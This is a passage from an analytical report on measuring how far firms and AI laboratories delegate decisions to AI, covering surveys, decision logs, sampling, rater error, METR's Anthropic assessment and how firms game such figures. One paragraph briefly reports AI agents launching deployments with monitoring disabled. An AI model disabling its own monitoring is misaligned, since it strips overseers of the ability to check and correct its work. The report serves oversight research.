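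The Census Bureau came closer to measuring delegation with a survey supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. It asked whether AI had performed a task that an employee used to do, supplemented an employee's task or introduced a new one. Firms that reported replacing tasks then said whether they had replaced a small, moderate or large number. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those asked.

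Of the firms using AI, 66% used it only to supplement employees' tasks. Of those that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number, according to Bonney and colleagues. If 18% of firms use AI, at most about 2% of all firms have used it to replace more than a small number of tasks (18% × 34% × 29%).

The result is useful evidence about jobs, but a poor measure of the share of decisions delegated to AI. The insurer would probably tick "a small number" because it has handed over two tasks, settling phone claims and drafting the decisions in stream B, but those tasks cover 95,000 of its 100,000 claims.

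The Census Bureau plans to repeat the supplement and move three AI questions into the regular survey, according to *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), a summary of the official notice by the training company Learn Laws. These questions cover generative AI, AI's effect on total employment and its effect on new employees, but not who makes decisions.

### The UK survey of financial firms

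The closest thing to an official survey of delegation comes from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms, including 50 UK banks and 19 insurers, described their AI use cases, the separate purposes for which they use AI.

The firms reported that 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. They rated 62% of use cases as low in materiality, 22% as medium and 16% as high. A third of all use cases came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022. In July 2026 the FCA's page for the survey still presented the 2024 edition, so the figures are getting old, especially since firms expected their median number of use cases to rise from 9 to 21 within three years.

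The report doesn't make clear what its 24% figure for semi-autonomous use cases is a percentage of. These use cases can make a range of decisions alone but involve people in critical or unclear ones. The report puts them at "24% of those" with automated decision-making, which would be 13% of all use cases (0.24 × 0.55). But the next sentence gives the fully autonomous 2% as a share of all AI applications, so the 24% may have been meant that way too. A third possibility is that the 24% is a share of firms, since the chart's label describes its figures as percentages of firms. Anyone quoting the 24% should mention that its base is unclear.

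Even with that resolved, the share of use cases that are fully autonomous can differ from the share of decisions that AI makes. The insurer might list three use cases: paying phone claims, drafting decisions in stream B and scoring house fires for fraud. Only the first is fully autonomous, so the share is 33%, although that use case decides 70% of the claims. If the insurer then bought 17 small tools for jobs like taking minutes and tidying spreadsheets, the share would fall to 5%, with no change in how any claim is decided.

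The 2% figure could greatly understate delegation in the same way. Suppose that, of 100 use cases, two are fully autonomous and make a million decisions each, while the other 98 are involved in 10,000 decisions each. The two autonomous ones would account for 67% of the decisions. A program that checks every card payment for fraud could easily make a million decisions.

The share of use cases that are autonomous can also overstate how much a firm delegates to AI. A small lender whose only AI system blocks suspicious logins would report that 100% of its use cases were autonomous, even if its staff decided every loan.

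Large banks also dominate the total. The median large international bank had 49 use cases, more than five times the overall median of nine. The published results don't break down autonomy by materiality, so the autonomous 2% could all be trivial or all be important.

### Questions that would measure delegation

A survey of delegation should name one type of decision at a time and ask for counts, because otherwise each firm will choose its own unit of counting. For insurers, the type could be decisions on claims, and a short questionnaire might look like this.

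| Question about last year | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. How many claims did you decide, including any that another company decided for you? | 100,000 |
| 2. In how many did software's decision take effect without a person acting on that claim? | 70,000 |
| 3. In how many did software propose a decision that a person then approved, changed or rejected? | 25,000 |
| 4. How many of those proposals did the person change or reject? | 250 |
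| 5. How many of the claims in questions 2 and 3 went through software that uses AI? | 95,000 |
| 6. How many of the claims in questions 2 and 3 went through another company's software? | None |
| 7. Did these figures come from system records, a sample of claims or an estimate? | System records |

The fifth answer confirms that the software is AI, and the first three give a fully automated share of 70%, or 95% if every AI-drafted approval counts in full. The fourth gives an override rate of 1%, which can't establish the approval weight unless the reviewers are tested. Asking the first three questions again about refusals alone would show whether software makes most of the decisions that hurt people.

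Question 5 comes late because respondents may not be able to answer it. A claims manager can usually find out whether anybody opened a file, but may not know whether the software that handled it is a neural network or a list of rules. In the UK survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had built it.

Many firms will therefore not know some of the answers. About one in ten couldn't answer the Census Bureau's yes-or-no question even before the change of name, and counts are harder to provide. The regulator should let firms answer "don't know" and publish the overall share as a range.

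Firms that don't reply could cause a larger error. Suppose half of all insurers delegate 80% of their claims to AI and the other half delegate 20%, so the average is 50%. If 5% of the first group and 10% of the second reply, the survey will report 40%. Adjusting for size and industry won't correct this if the two groups are otherwise alike. Making the survey compulsory would help.

Some respondents will also give answers that suit their interests. An executive who wants to impress investors may exaggerate how much AI does, but would have reason to understate it under a cap. Some respondents will report under question 3 what belongs under question 2, particularly where a draft takes effect unless someone objects within a day. The instructions should say that silence doesn't count as approval.

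Survey questions about AI will need rewording as the technology changes, and each new wording could change the answers even if delegation hasn't changed. A statistics office can measure this effect by sending the old wording to a random half of the firms for one round and the new wording to the rest. If the new wording raised the reported figure from 10% to 17%, the office could measure that difference to within about one percentage point with 10,000 replies to each version.

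## Collecting and checking the figures

That questionnaire's last question asked whether the insurer's figures came from system records, a sample of claims or an estimate. An outsider can check records and samples, but has to take an estimate on trust. Checking requires a log of individual decisions, a random sample from it, people to classify the sampled cases, and an auditor independent of the firm.

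### What the log must hold

A usable log has at least seven entries for each decision. The right-hand column shows the EU AI Act's minimum for one kind of high-risk system, software that uses faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance.

| Entry | Invented example from stream B | AI Act minimum for remote biometric identification |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | Boiler claim | Not listed |
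| System and version | Claims software, March update | Not listed |
| System's proposal | Refuse | The input that led to a match |
| Reviewer | Staff code 17 | The people who verified the result |
| Time spent | 1 minute 50 seconds | Start and end of each use of the system |
| Final outcome | Refused | Not listed |
| Weight | $2,000 claimed | Not listed |

Other high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, must automatically record events that help people spot risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act doesn't list what each log must contain. Whoever controls the logs must keep them for at least six months.

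Even once these duties apply, such logs will be a weak basis for calculating a delegation share. They record what the AI system does, so they leave out claims handled by people without it and can't give the total number of decisions. Six months of logs is too little for a yearly figure, because an auditor arriving in March might find nothing from before September. The insurer also wouldn't have to keep these logs, since phone and house claims aren't on the Act's high-risk list.

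The insurer's total number of claims should come from a source other than its decision log, such as the letters it sends to claimants. Suppose it sent 100,000 letters but the log has 97,000 entries, of which 67,900 are for fully automated decisions. The automated share is 70% of the logged claims, but it could be from 67.9% to 70.9% of all claims, depending on how many of the missing 3,000 decisions were fully automated.

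The insurer will usually have to store the log itself, because it holds the customers' data, but it may have a motive to edit the entries. One safeguard is for the insurer to send the regulator a hash of the log every night. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. This would expose later edits, but not entries that were false when they were recorded.

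In AI laboratories, the software being measured may also be able to interfere with the measurement. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges "simple ways to disable monitoring". Agents should therefore not be permitted to change the records of their own work.

### Drawing the sample

A computer can count entries, but someone has to read individual claims to find out whether "staff code 17" stands for a real review. The number of cases to read depends on how precise the answer must be:

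n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here *n* is the number of cases, *p* is the expected share, *e* is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for a 95% confidence level. *n* is largest when *p* = 0.5. At that share, a margin of 3 percentage points needs about 1,067 cases, and a margin of 1 point needs 9,604.

Suppose a sample of 1,067 cases puts a firm's share at 48%, and the law caps it at 50%. The margin of error is 3 points, which gives a range of 45% to 51%, so the sample can't show that the firm is under the cap. If the true share were exactly 50%, about one sample in ten would still come out at 48% or lower. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 cases.

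A firm that measures 52% could also have a true share below the 50% cap, so the law has to specify whether the firm or the regulator has the burden of proof. With a sample of 1,067 cases, the cap works like a 47% cap on the measured share if firms must prove that they comply, and a 53% cap if the regulator must prove that they don't.

The regulator should pick the cases at random after the firm has closed its log for the year, because a firm that knew the cases in advance could review them more carefully than the rest. It should also pick cases individually rather than in batches by reviewer, because one reviewer's approvals tend to resemble each other. Taking 50 claims from each of 21 reviewers would be more convenient, but if the correlation between a reviewer's approvals is 0.1, those 1,050 claims carry only as much information as 178 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to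 about 7 points.

A share weighted by money needs a different sampling method. A simple random sample of 1,067 claims would include only about 53 house fires, although house fires account for 76% of total claim value. Auditors deal with this by making each claim's chance of selection proportional to its value, which would raise the number of house fires in the sample to about 808.

### When the raters are wrong

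Reading more cases doesn't help if the readers misclassify them. Suppose raters mistake 10% of delegated decisions for human ones and 5% of human decisions for delegated ones. A firm with a true share of 52% would then measure 49.2% (0.52 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.05), and would appear to comply however large the sample was. If the regulator knows both error rates, it can undo the damage:

true share = (measured share − 5%) / (1 − 10% − 5%)

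This gives 52% again. But estimating the error rates requires cases whose right answers everyone accepts, and people will disagree about the right answers for approvals such as those in stream B.

The usual first check is to have two people classify the same cases separately. Suppose they judge whether the reviewer really decided each of 200 approvals. Both say no for 150 and yes for 10, and they split on the other 40, with each rater saying no for 20 of them. They agree on 80% of cases, which seems respectable. However, each of them says no 85% of the time, so they would agree on 74.5% by luck alone. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts the luck:

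kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is 0.22, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The definition of a real review is probably too vague, and the regulator should rewrite it before collecting more data.

An AI rater is cheap enough to classify every case, which removes sampling error but not classification error. Two copies of one model may agree almost perfectly because they make the same mistakes, so a high kappa between them is weak evidence that they are accurate. Anthropic's index carries the same risk because it uses Claude to grade Claude's role.

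Having people recheck a random sample of the AI's ratings helps correct the overall figure. Suppose an AI rates 60% of the insurer's 25,000 approvals as nominal. People recheck 500 of them, moving 12% of those 500 into the nominal group and 3% out of it. The corrected figure is 69%, give or take 3.3 percentage points. The 500 human ratings alone would have had a margin of about 4 points, so the AI's other 24,500 ratings narrowed the margin by less than a point.

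A new version of the rater can also change the measured share when the firm has changed nothing, for example if the new model grades more strictly. To detect this, the regulator would need to keep some of last year's cases and have the new model grade them too.

### What AI laboratories could record

AI laboratories keep unusually detailed records of their agents' work, but *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting of how much research the laboratories automate or how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and rates each for feasibility and the sensitivity of the information. Six of them are relevant to delegation or to checking it.

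| Metric | What the company would record | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in high-stakes decisions | How AI contributed to each major decision | Low to moderate | High |
| Researchers' time | Hours by activity, from software that watches their screens | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI permission lists | What AI may do, and with what human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
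| Defects in AI output | Errors, when they came to light, and what review the work had | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Use of computing power | The split between training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |

The first metric is the closest to a delegation share, but it is hard to collect and highly sensitive. Capital share is the easiest to collect. However, it rises whenever a company buys a bigger training run, whether a human or an AI made the decision.

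Chan and colleagues suggest attaching the survey on high-stakes decisions to forms that staff already sign, such as the approval for a training run. Staff would tick whether AI generated the options, supplied analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant change. The last box nearly describes a decision that AI drafts and a person approves. Researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations. Even honest answers could be wrong, since only 15% of the analysts in Anthropic's trial mentioned the agent that had swayed most of their choices.

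Permission lists don't rely on anyone's memory, but the written rule may differ from what happens, because managers grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them. An auditor could compare the list with the log. If the list requires a person to approve every training run and the log shows a run with no approver, either the list doesn't match practice or the log is wrong.

Staff surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In a 2025 METR trial (abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but AI had increased their time by 19%. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's software, but the misjudgement is still a reason for caution about self-reports. In May 2026, METR (2026)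 concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

### Proposed reporting standards

Pistillo and colleagues' proposed standard sets automation levels for each category of task and lists reserved decisions. Companies would also measure how quickly people respond by adding up three delays: from an agent's action to the automated flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers could handle about 50 a week, as at Anthropic, clearing them would take almost two years. Reviewers would presumably speed up in an emergency, but a government could tell from a lengthening delay that human review was failing, which it could not tell from a share measured once a year.

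Pistillo and colleagues propose letting companies report the figures confidentially to government, publish them in safety reports that state laws already require, or do both. At present, companies choose their own metrics and publish when they like.

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California's Government Operations Agency published on 16 November 2026, recommends mandatory reporting of automation levels. Pistillo and colleagues describe the recommended reporting as similar to Anthropic's. That leaves a lot undecided, since Anthropic reports only aggregate shares. The state report also recommends that licensed auditors give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

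According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, California's proposed limit on AI-run research would apply to computing power. A meter can measure computing power, but an auditor would still have to determine which of it was used for AI-run research, because agents and researchers can run experiments on the same chips in the same week.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has already allowed one in-depth outside check, in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, with about fifteen interviews and access to internal data. Checking this one company therefore took roughly half a year of one person's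 work.

The study measured growth in benchmark scores rather than the share of decisions delegated to AI, but many of the same problems arose. It estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny reports, so the choice of method mattered more than the statistical error. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. A regulator with only the polls would have had a very different impression, although individual productivity and the pace of a company's progress are different quantities.

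Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material included the analysis of what might slow further progress. According to METR, Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might speed up its competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap.

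That is a serious argument, particularly for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. METR also kept the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But a planned check of how much computing power went to safety work was dropped midway, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, and an auditor working by invitation can do little to insist on such a check.

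The assessment also produced a real example of a figure close to a threshold. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the report. That version said it was plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. "Not yet 2" was defensible as a central estimate, but it hid how close the figure was to 2, which a published range would have shown.

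### Metrics without limits

Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of progress. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) observe in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value that would trigger a limit for metrics that describe who does the work, such as automation levels and how often people intervene. Anthropic can report that Claude leads 26% of its research, but no one knows whether 40% would change what the company does.

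There are reasonable arguments against naming a number. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the risk behind it. Chan and colleagues add that AI might automate nearly everything while one human task, such as choosing the research direction, still holds back progress. Automating that last task could speed up research dramatically but barely change the metric.

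Waiting also carries a risk, because a company that sets its limit after seeing its figures can pick one it already meets. A provisional limit could trigger an outside review instead of a halt, so an error in either direction would do less damage. The company would have to state in advance whether the trigger applies to the central estimate or to the end of the range.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a trigger that doesn't require measuring the share. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, work on that piece would stop until somebody could, and repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release its work. This tests whether people understand what they approve, which a log doesn't record. However, the auditors would select important work by judgement, so their pass rate wouldn't apply to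 the laboratory as a whole. If they also drew 300 pieces at random and people could explain 240, the laboratory could report that somebody understood 80% of its work, give or take 4.5 percentage points.

### What checking costs

Large companies most readily object that the figures are confidential. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the sensitive metrics in confidence, potentially as totals for the industry. Industry totals protect firms when there are thousands of them, but much less when there are only a few large laboratories. If three laboratories of equal size average 30%, one whose own share is 26% can work out that the other two average 32%. Giving the regulator the full figures and publishing only ranges would probably protect them better.

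Auditors also need protection from the companies. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them (CalMatters). METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it receives access to models and free use of them (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). California's panel suggested that the state might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them, which would remove much of the pressure.

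Checking takes up a larger share of a small firm's time, because the required sample shrinks much less than the firm does. If two raters spend ten minutes each on a claim, checking 1,067 claims takes about 356 hours, or 1.7% of the time the insurer's staff spend on claims. An insurer one-fiftieth the size, with 2,000 claims, would still need to check 696 for the same margin of error. That would take 232 hours, more than half of the 417 hours its staff spend on claims in a year. A regulator could instead draw about 21 claims from each of 50 small insurers, which would take seven hours per insurer. This would measure the group well, but each firm's figure would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, far too wide to enforce a cap.

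Collecting these figures reduces the privacy of staff and customers. A log that shows how long each reviewer spent on each claim also lets a manager rank the reviewers by speed, which could encourage the hasty approvals the log is meant to expose. Software that classifies what researchers have on their screens is more intrusive, and it misses any thinking they do away from the computer. Replacing staff names with codes would help if someone outside the firm's management held the key linking codes to names. Auditors also need to see real claims, including medical letters and photographs of people's homes, so the sample should be no larger than the required precision needs it to be.

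## How each measure can be gamed

A firm can lower its delegation share without making any false log entries that an auditor could catch. A regulator can test each measure by looking for the easiest change that lowers the reported figure while software decides exactly as much as before. The insurer's fully automated share by number of claims, which starts at 70%, is very easy to lower.

### Bundling, padding and relabelling

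Bundling means recording many decisions as one. If the insurer records stream A as seven batches of 10,000 claims, it reports 7 automated decisions out of 30,007, or 0.02%. The insurer only has to edit one definition, and claimants notice no difference. It could defend the change on the grounds that the software applies the same rules to every claim in a batch.

Padding means adding trivial human decisions. Adjusters might record as decisions which letter template they chose or whether they replied by post or email. If they record 40,000 of these, software makes 70,000 of 140,000 decisions and the share falls to 50%. At five seconds each, the padding takes 56 hours of staff time a year. Under a cap on the share, the extra human decisions would also let the insurer automate more decisions.

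Relabelling means moving a decision into another category without changing who really makes it. If a clerk clicks "approve" on every phone claim, stream A becomes AI-drafted approvals and the fully automated share falls to 0%, as it does under the literal EU test. The clicking would take 19 hours a year at one second per claim, or less with an "approve all" button. Sending the phone claims to an outside handler also reduces the share to 0% if suppliers' decisions don't count.

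### The same moves against other measures

Bundling and padding distort the total weight of the decisions, so they mostly fail when the weights are based on something a firm can't split or multiply at will, such as the money claimed. Relabelling changes how much of each decision AI appears to have made, so better weights don't prevent it.

The next table applies each move to the insurer. It assumes that the padded decisions involve no money and no refusals.

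| Measure | Before | Bundling | Padding | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully automated only** | | | | |
| Number of decisions | 70% | 0.02% | 50% | 0% |
| Hours by hand | 17.7% | 17.7% | 17.7% | 0% |
| Money claimed | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Refusals | 18.9% | 18.9% | 18.9% | 0% |
| **With AI-drafted approvals** | | | | |
| Number of decisions | 95% | 83.3% | 67.9% | 95% |
| Hours replaced | 47.3% | 47.3% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
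| Money claimed | 24.2% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Refusals | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% |

Relabelling refusals takes the least work. A clerk needs to click only on the 1,400 phone claims that the software would refuse, which takes 23 minutes a year.

An insurer could try to relabel AI decisions as human ones by having a clerk click to approve each claim the AI drafted. This doesn't lower its measured share if the regulator counts approved AI drafts as delegated. A regulator who thinks it unfair to count careful approvals in full can use a seeded-error test, which plants errors in the drafts and reduces the count according to how many the clerk catches. An insurer whose clerk misses every planted error gets no reduction.

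### What works instead

A firm measured by hours replaced can overstate how long its human work takes. If the insurer reported eight hours for each house fire instead of four, its share would fall from 47.3% to 31.4%. But 5,000 fires at eight hours each would need 40,000 hours of adjusters' time, and the payroll would show only 20,000. It would be harder to detect if the insurer counted 10,000 hours of managers' meetings and training courses as work on the house fires. The share would fall to 37.7%, and the hours would match the payroll because the insurer did pay for them. An auditor might still notice that hours per fire had risen from four to six with the same adjusters and the same number of fires.

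If decisions are weighted by money, a firm can lower its fully automated share by reclassifying transactions. Suppose people in the insurer's finance department approve $236 million of transfers between its own bank accounts. If those transfers count as decisions, the total rises from $264 million to $500 million and the fully automated share falls from 5.3% to 2.8%. The insurer could also send broken phones to a repair shop instead of paying cash, and record each repair as a service with no claim value. The fully automated share would then be zero, although the software would still decide who got a repair.

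The insurer can lower its count of automated refusals by recording them as something else. Its software could mark 1,400 phone claims as "awaiting documents" and never reopen them, which would leave no automated refusals to count. Or it could offer $20 on each $200 claim and record a payment. A regulator could prevent both by counting every claimant who receives less than half of what they claimed within 90 days, however the insurer records the result. The insurer could respond by paying 51% of each claim, but that would cost it $142,800 a year, and the claimants would at least receive the money.

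A count of tasks depends on who writes the list. If the insurer counts each of its three streams as one task, software performs one of the three alone, or 33%. If the insurer splits the house fire work into eight tasks, such as inspecting the roof and interviewing the neighbours, software performs one of ten alone, or 10%.

Automation levels depend heavily on written procedures, which are easy to change. The insurer could hold every phone payment for an hour to give a supervisor the chance to object. That would move stream A from level 8 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the share of decisions at level 7 or above would fall from 70% to zero, even if no supervisor ever reviewed a payment.

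| Measure | Cheapest manoeuvre | Sign that reveals it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | Bundling | Many more letters to claimants than recorded decisions | Count one decision for each claim with its own outcome |
| Number of decisions, if the rules forbid bundling | Padding | A jump in human decisions with no extra claims or staff | Fix the list of decision types in advance |
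| Any fully automated share | Relabelling | Approvals that take a second or two | Weight approvals by a seeded-error test |
| Tasks | Splitting human work into more tasks | Human tasks much narrower than automated ones | Give every firm the same task list |
| Hours replaced | Charging overheads to human cases | More hours per case with the same staff and caseload | Count only time spent on a case; time a random sample |
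| Money | Adding internal transfers | A total that exceeds the claims in the accounts | Count only claims by outsiders, and value repairs at cost |
| Consequential outcomes, with approvals counted | Recording refusals as unfinished claims | A growing pile of claims that never close | Measure what the claimant received |
| Automation level | Adding a veto that nobody uses | No vetoes, even of planted errors | Grade what people did, not the written procedure |

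Most of these signs can have an innocent cause. House fire claims may take longer because builders have become harder to find, and an insurer may have a backlog of claims because claimants forget to send receipts. An auditor would need to look at individual cases before concluding that a firm had gamed its figure.

### French firms with 49 employees

Gaming can also show up across firms, which tend to cluster just below the threshold where a rule starts to apply. The best-known example comes from French labour law, which required firms with 50 or more employees to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, create a profit-sharing plan and send the government monthly details of their employment contracts, among other duties.

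*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms fell gradually as size increased, then dropped sharply between 49 and 50 employees. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. The distortion extended beyond the threshold, with too many firms from about 46 to 49 employees and too few from 50 to somewhere near 59.

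The incentive behind this was fairly modest. Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. In their model, going from 49 to 50 employees added costs of only about a fifth of an average worker's yearly wage.

Garicano and colleagues doubt that lying about headcounts explains much of the drop at 50 employees. An employee is hard to hide, and France had roughly one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more staff. Investment per worker, which firms had no reason to misreport, also rose around the threshold, as it would if firms were buying machines instead of hiring. Some owners may have split their businesses into subsidiaries. The drop was smaller when the researchers added subsidiaries together, but it also appeared among firms that belonged to no group.

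So the headcounts were probably mostly accurate, and the rule changed how firms behaved. A cap on delegation could also have that effect. One insurer might report 49% because it kept people deciding claims it would otherwise have automated, which is the purpose of the cap, and another because it padded its total. A cluster just below 50% would contain both kinds of firm, and regulators couldn't tell from the cluster alone how many there were of each.

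Padding would probably be more common than hidden employees, though, because a firm may be able to stay at 49% delegated just by recording more decisions made by people, such as which letter template to use. Staying at 49 employees means giving up whatever the fiftieth would have produced.

Even so, a regulator can easily look for clusters using the figures that firms already report. Suppose 30 insurers report shares between 45% and 55%, and 26 of them are below a 50% cap. If each insurer were equally likely to fall on either side of the cap, 26 or more would fall below it only about once in 34,000 times. The regulator would have good reason to audit the 26.

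But the test works only if the measure is fairly precise. Garicano and colleagues show that with enough random error in the headcounts, the effect of the French rules would be almost impossible to see. If each insurer's share is estimated from a sample with a margin of error of 3 percentage points, insurers that aim for 49% will mostly report shares between 46% and 52%, and the cluster will be harder to detect.

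### Layoff notices in New York

New York State offers a more direct test of what employers report about automation. In March 2025 its labour department added a checkbox to the notice that employers file before a mass layoff, for them to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Those who tick it must name the technology.

National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation. On 3 December 2026, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) also reported that no notice had cited AI, though its phrase "in the year since" may cover only that first year.

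None of the 160 companies ticked the box. If each had a 2% chance of having layoffs that automation contributed to, and all answered truthfully, there would be only about a 4% chance of this result. Either automation very rarely contributed to these layoffs or some employers didn't report it.

National figures give a different impression. Employers cited AI for 142,393 US job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Giella takes these figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts. The figures count jobs instead of companies, cover the whole country and are mostly from after New York's first year, so they can't show that any particular notice was false.

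The national figures may also be too high, because companies may prefer blaming AI for job cuts to admitting that sales are falling. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour data didn't support the total at that point. An employer could therefore exaggerate AI's role to investors while leaving it off a government form.

The notices can show zero AI-related layoffs without any evasion, partly because they cover only large layoffs. A mass layoff must involve 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 who make up a third of the site (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*). In July 2026 a nurses' union blamed AI software for 12 layoffs at the Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, and the hospital called the union's claims inaccurate (Thubron, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses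 with AI*). Whoever is right, 12 layoffs are too few to count as a mass layoff. A company that automates work and doesn't replace people who leave wouldn't file a notice either.

Employers may also have misunderstood the question. Gutstein and Uddin describe the checkbox as mandatory, but the legislature never amended the underlying law to mention it, so some employers may have thought it optional. National Law Review adds that employers may not know whether their AI counts as "automation", or whether it must be the only cause of the layoffs. If an employer leaves the box blank for one of these reasons, the count is wrong even though the employer isn't evading anything.

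The zero is therefore weak evidence either of evasion or that nobody lost a job to automation. To separate the explanations, the state could pick 50 notices at random and ask former and remaining staff who or what now does the work. If automation played no part in any of the 50, it probably played a part in fewer than 6% of all the notices.

California will require more detail from 2027. Employers must report how many layoffs AI or other automation caused, which job functions it will take over and what type of technology is involved, according to National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026). An auditor can check those details against the work. But the duty applies only when technology caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part", and the employer makes that judgement, as under New York City's hiring law. Employers would find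 it harder to avoid a question they all had to answer, such as who or what now does each laid-off worker's main tasks.

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that comes closer to this. It would require yearly estimates of the jobs lost, gained and left unfilled because of AI, and a description of the tasks AI performs. According to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), the governor hadn't signed it by 22 July. The bill covers publicly traded companies of any size and other businesses with more than 50 employees, so a private company could avoid it by keeping to 50 or fewer employees.

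A low delegation share can mislead in the same ways as New York's zero. An insurer that covers only house fires and an insurer whose clerk clicks through 70,000 phone claims both report that 0% of their decisions are fully automated. A regulator could quickly distinguish them by checking the clerk's approval times, but not from the percentage alone.

### Reporting two measures together

A regulator could make gaming harder by requiring two measures that respond to different tricks. One sensible pair is the share by number of decisions, with approvals weighted by a seeded-error test, and the share of hours replaced. If the test gives stream B a weight of 0.8, the insurer starts at 90% by number and 47.3% by hours. Adding 40,000 trivial decisions lowers the share by number to 64.3% but barely changes the share of hours. Recording meeting time as work on house fires lowers the share of hours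 but not the share by number.

The insurer could use both tricks at once, but the two figures would have to be consistent. If it added 40,000 human decisions and 10,000 human hours, it would have to explain why choosing a letter template takes fifteen minutes. If people really did the padding work, lowering the share of hours to 40% would take another 7,167 hours, compared with 56 hours when only the number of decisions mattered. Having people decide some of the phone claims would probably be cheaper.

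Measuring the share by both number and money also helps to reveal bundling. When the insurer bundles stream A into seven batches, its share by number collapses but its share by money stays at 5.3%. The average automated decision is then worth $2 million instead of $200, which is far too high for a claim on a cracked phone screen. Using both measures doesn't help against relabelling if they cover only fully automated decisions, because having a person click once per claim takes both shares to zero.

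More measures give a firm more room to choose which figure to report. The insurer can truthfully describe itself as 70% automated by number of claims or 0.6% automated by money refused, and it would probably publish whichever figure suits it better. A firm can also gain by choosing among equally good measures. If it has five independent estimates of the same share, each with a margin of error of 3 points, and reports the lowest, its figure will on average be about 1.8 points too low.

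This is a strong objection to letting firms pick their own measures, as AI companies do now. It has much less force if the regulator names two measures in advance and requires every firm to report both each year. An insurer could still advertise the lower figure, but the regulator would also have the higher one.

Adding more measures also makes it more likely that a compliant firm will be flagged by mistake, if firms must stay below a limit on every measure. Suppose random error puts a compliant firm over the limit 5% of the time on each measure, and the errors are independent. About 10% of compliant firms would then exceed at least one limit with two measures, and about 26% would with six.

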